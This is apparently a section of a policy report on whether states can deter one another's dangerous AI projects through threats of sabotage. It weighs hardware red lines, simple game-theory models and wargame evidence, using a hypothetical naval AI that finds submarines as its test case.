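The United States and China do at least discuss AI. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), their AI diplomacy improved after the two leaders met in May 2026. AI was also among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that September (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But each side can still misread the other's signals. Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team believed it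 was showing restraint, while the Chinese team thought the Americans were getting ready to fight.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections, which would make red lines easier to monitor. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The state might also have to threaten assets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI. To inspect a small sonar project, for example, it might have to threaten a rival's ports, even though the laboratory could turn out to be harmless. Most governments would see such a demand as blackmail and resist it.

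### Moving the line back to hardware

MIRI would prefer a much earlier red line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. States can watch chip factories and large data centres far more easily than they can judge what a model can do. An earlier line would also leave more time to respond, though MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

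An AI model that finds submarines needs so few chips that it could easily fall below a threshold based on computing power. To stop that one model, states would have to threaten thousands of harmless computer rooms in universities and small companies.

Hardware limits would do more to restrain hacking systems. The best of these are developed from large general models, so a limit on large data centres would also slow the next generation of hacking tools, though it would not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded. A government worried that its nuclear command network could be hacked might therefore support MIRI's proposal even if it considered superintelligence a fantasy.

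### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics demand too much precision in red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Laws also constrain people despite using words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that some lines are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example. They would start with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If the talks failed, an early act of sabotage would warn the rival that it had gone too far.

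A vague line can even work better than a precise one. Suppose a navy improves its detection range one kilometre at a time, starting from 10 kilometres. It gains 1 unit of value from each extra kilometre and would lose 10 units if it provoked sabotage, so it continues as long as the next kilometre has less than a 10% chance of provoking sabotage. If it knows the line is at 30 kilometres, it stops just short of 30. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 kilometres, each step is riskier than the last, and it stops at 20 kilometres, where the risk reaches 10%.

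This assumes the other side always notices when the navy crosses the line. If it notices only one crossing in five, each step has at most about a 1.2% chance of provoking a response, and the navy goes all the way to 30 kilometres.

The comparison with the power grid is therefore misleading for narrow projects. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and only the response is in doubt, but a navy could improve a sonar model without anyone outside it knowing. The comparison with law has a similar weakness, because rival navies have no court to examine the evidence and decide what was reasonable.

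Uncertainty about the technology may also be dangerous. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about what AI can do raises the risk of miscalculation, and that faster development of AGI could make relations more stable by ending that uncertainty. Faster development seems less likely to help with a system for finding submarines, because its owner would keep its performance secret even after finishing it, and the uncertainty could last for decades.

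### Would the threat outweigh the gain?

A threat of quiet sabotage is believable because states have carried it out before, but the rival may reasonably doubt that it would stop a project with good backups. A threat of open attack is less believable against a nuclear-armed power. MIRI suggests that a state could demonstrate its determination by escalating one step at a time. However, Wildeford and Delaney point out that people see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Improving sonar is even more normal than training AI. The threat would be most believable from a country such as Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all at sea.

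Even a believable threat may be too weak. Let G be the value of a working system to its owner, C the cost of trying to build it, and s the chance that sabotage stops it for good. If the threat involves nothing beyond sabotaging the project, the owner has a reason to give up only when

$$s > 1 - \frac{C}{G}$$

The threat of sabotage deters the least valuable projects most easily. For example, a system for finding submarines that is worth 100 and costs 2 is worth attempting unless sabotage works more than 98% of the time. An ordinary sonar upgrade that also costs 2 but is worth only 5 stops being worthwhile once sabotage works 60% of the time.

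The threatening state could add a punishment. If sabotage works half the time, the submarine finder is still worth 48 on average after its costs, so the punishment has to do the owner more harm than that to deter them. MIRI similarly concludes that because sabotage would probably only delay a superintelligence project, MAIM would require states to threaten something broader, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Strategists often consider punishment more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

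The threat of sabotage is more likely to deter a narrow project because the stakes are usually lower. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter leaders who believe superintelligence will decide whether they dominate the world or fall under a rival's control. Few leaders would believe that about sonar, but those who expected a system for finding submarines to win them a nuclear war might be almost as hard to deter.

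Deterrence also requires leaders to consider the threat. MIRI notes that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the gamble looked good on average. But a small sonar project doesn't require an enormous investment, and an admiral might approve it as a routine upgrade without asking the head of government or thinking much about foreign red lines.

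### Retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious red line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons would very probably survive, and its retaliation would very probably succeed. Nuclear weapons are also unlikely to escape their owner's control, and everyone understands the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

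Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM relies on stopping a project early and needs neither retaliation nor attribution.

They are right about deterrence by denial, but if early sabotage is meant as a warning, the victim has to recognise it as sabotage and understand what provoked it. The managers at Natanz blamed human error for the damage there. Secretly corrupting the data for a navy's sonar model might waste years of work, but it wouldn't warn the navy of anything. A warning clear enough for the navy to understand would prompt it to check its files.

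Their answer also leaves out the victim's retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the United States' 2018 warning that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States would then have deterred the sabotage. This objection could apply to a submarine finder too, because the country that owns it might mistake sabotage for preparations to attack that country's nuclear forces.

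If the victim can't identify the saboteur, it may retaliate against the wrong country. Participants in another exercise from the same RAND series as the one run by Predd and colleagues had to recommend an American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response.

### Models of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the race between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage, although both countries would be better off if they cooperated, and cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

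An example with invented payoffs (not Root's) shows how this works. Each country gets 4 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 5 and the victim gets 1. Each country does better by sabotaging, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 4) or sabotages too (2 instead of 1). Both therefore sabotage and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if neither had.

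Root's result supports the claim that states will sabotage each other, but not that the threat of sabotage will make them hold back, since both players can predict the sabotage and it still happens. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma also can't show whether a threat would deter, because neither player can respond to what the other has done.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. With the invented payoffs, for example, cooperation can last if each country threatens to answer any betrayal with sabotage in every later round, and both value each round at least a third as much as the one before it.

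A wonder weapon could undo this. If it raised the saboteur's payoff from 5 to 20, cooperation would last only if both countries valued each round at least 89% as much as the one before. Two countries that valued it at 90% could still cooperate. But if there were also a 10% chance after each round that one country would win outright and end the game, that figure would fall to 81%, too low to sustain cooperation. A submarine finder might raise the payoff that much and make an outright win possible against a country with all its nuclear weapons at sea, but it would do neither against most nuclear powers.

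In Root's last model, growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for the kind of restraint that Martin and Kelly already consider rational. This route to cooperation is less promising for an AI that finds submarines, because it creates few dangers that both sides share.

Rivals can also end up in a damaging race without any sabotage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up by putting less effort into reducing risks. If both think the benefits of being first outweigh the added risks, they are likely to speed up. If they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and that both have the same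 information. Neither assumption suits secret sonar research, since two navies could each build a submarine finder without knowing how good the other's was.

Building a weapon is also a different game from using it against an opponent that can retaliate. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives an example in which a country loses 1 by building nuclear weapons but can take 2 from its opponent if it gets them first. A country that builds alone therefore gains 1, while if both build, each loses 1, which makes building a prisoner's dilemma. Two navies might likewise feel compelled to build submarine finders that neither would dare to use for a first strike, so we can't use a model of the race to estimate how likely a nuclear attack is.

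### What players do in games

Games with human players can reveal reactions that a simple model leaves out. In the game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios's *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress in the game but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

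The developers drew on 43 games, which is a lot for exercises of this kind. But they relied partly on the impressions of the people running the games, and one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players also know that no one will die if they order an attack, and they were reacting to AI that could transform the world, which is much more frightening than AI that improves sonar. The games are reasonable evidence that people who fear a rival's AI may be tempted to attack, but not of how often real governments would do so.

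RAND's Two Moonshots exercise suggests that how people react to a rival's AI project depends on which danger worries them most. In six runs, participants advised the US president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. An AI that finds submarines gives officials far more reason to worry about falling behind than about losing control of the technology.

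### Concealment

A government that expects sabotage may hide its work. Wildeford and Delaney describe an option in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects, and deliberately makes their progress hard for China to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes money from research, and that a state that hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate reveals its hostile intentions.

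This reply is weaker for narrow projects. A navy could easily move a few dozen chips into a guarded building. Since naval research is normally secret, the secrecy would reveal very little about what the navy intended.

The threat of sabotage could also cause war by driving projects into hiding. In the earlier example from Debs and Monteiro's model, peace was secure only if the rival had a better than 72% chance of detecting the project. If the threat led navies to move their work to places where the chance of detection was 50% instead of 80%, peace would no longer be secure.

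Hardening could also leave missile strikes as a rival's only threat, as *Against racing to AGI* warns. A navy could protect its sonar model fairly cheaply with an isolated network and offline copies. Missiles would be a poor way to destroy a file stored in several places, and firing them could start a nuclear war. The rival might have no believable threat left, or it might launch the missiles anyway if it was frightened enough and thought it knew where all the copies were.

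### Constant sabotage

Sabotage could also become routine, as it did in the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, where it slowed both sides without stopping either. That isn't deterrence, though MIRI calls the dynamic stable, and it may be in the sense that neither side has a reason to stop.

Suppose two navies each need four years to build a submarine finder. If sabotage wastes a quarter of their work, both finish after five years and four months. Neither has gained on the other, although both have had an extra 16 months to develop decoys. If each navy carried out four sabotage operations a year, they would carry out about 43 in total. Even if each operation had only a 0.5% chance of causing a serious crisis, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 19%.

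Constant sabotage would also make warnings harder to understand. A navy that found corrupted files every few months would have no reason to think that the latest case meant it had crossed a red line. The navy would also have less reason to comply, because a rival unable to confirm that the navy had abandoned its submarine finder might keep corrupting its files.
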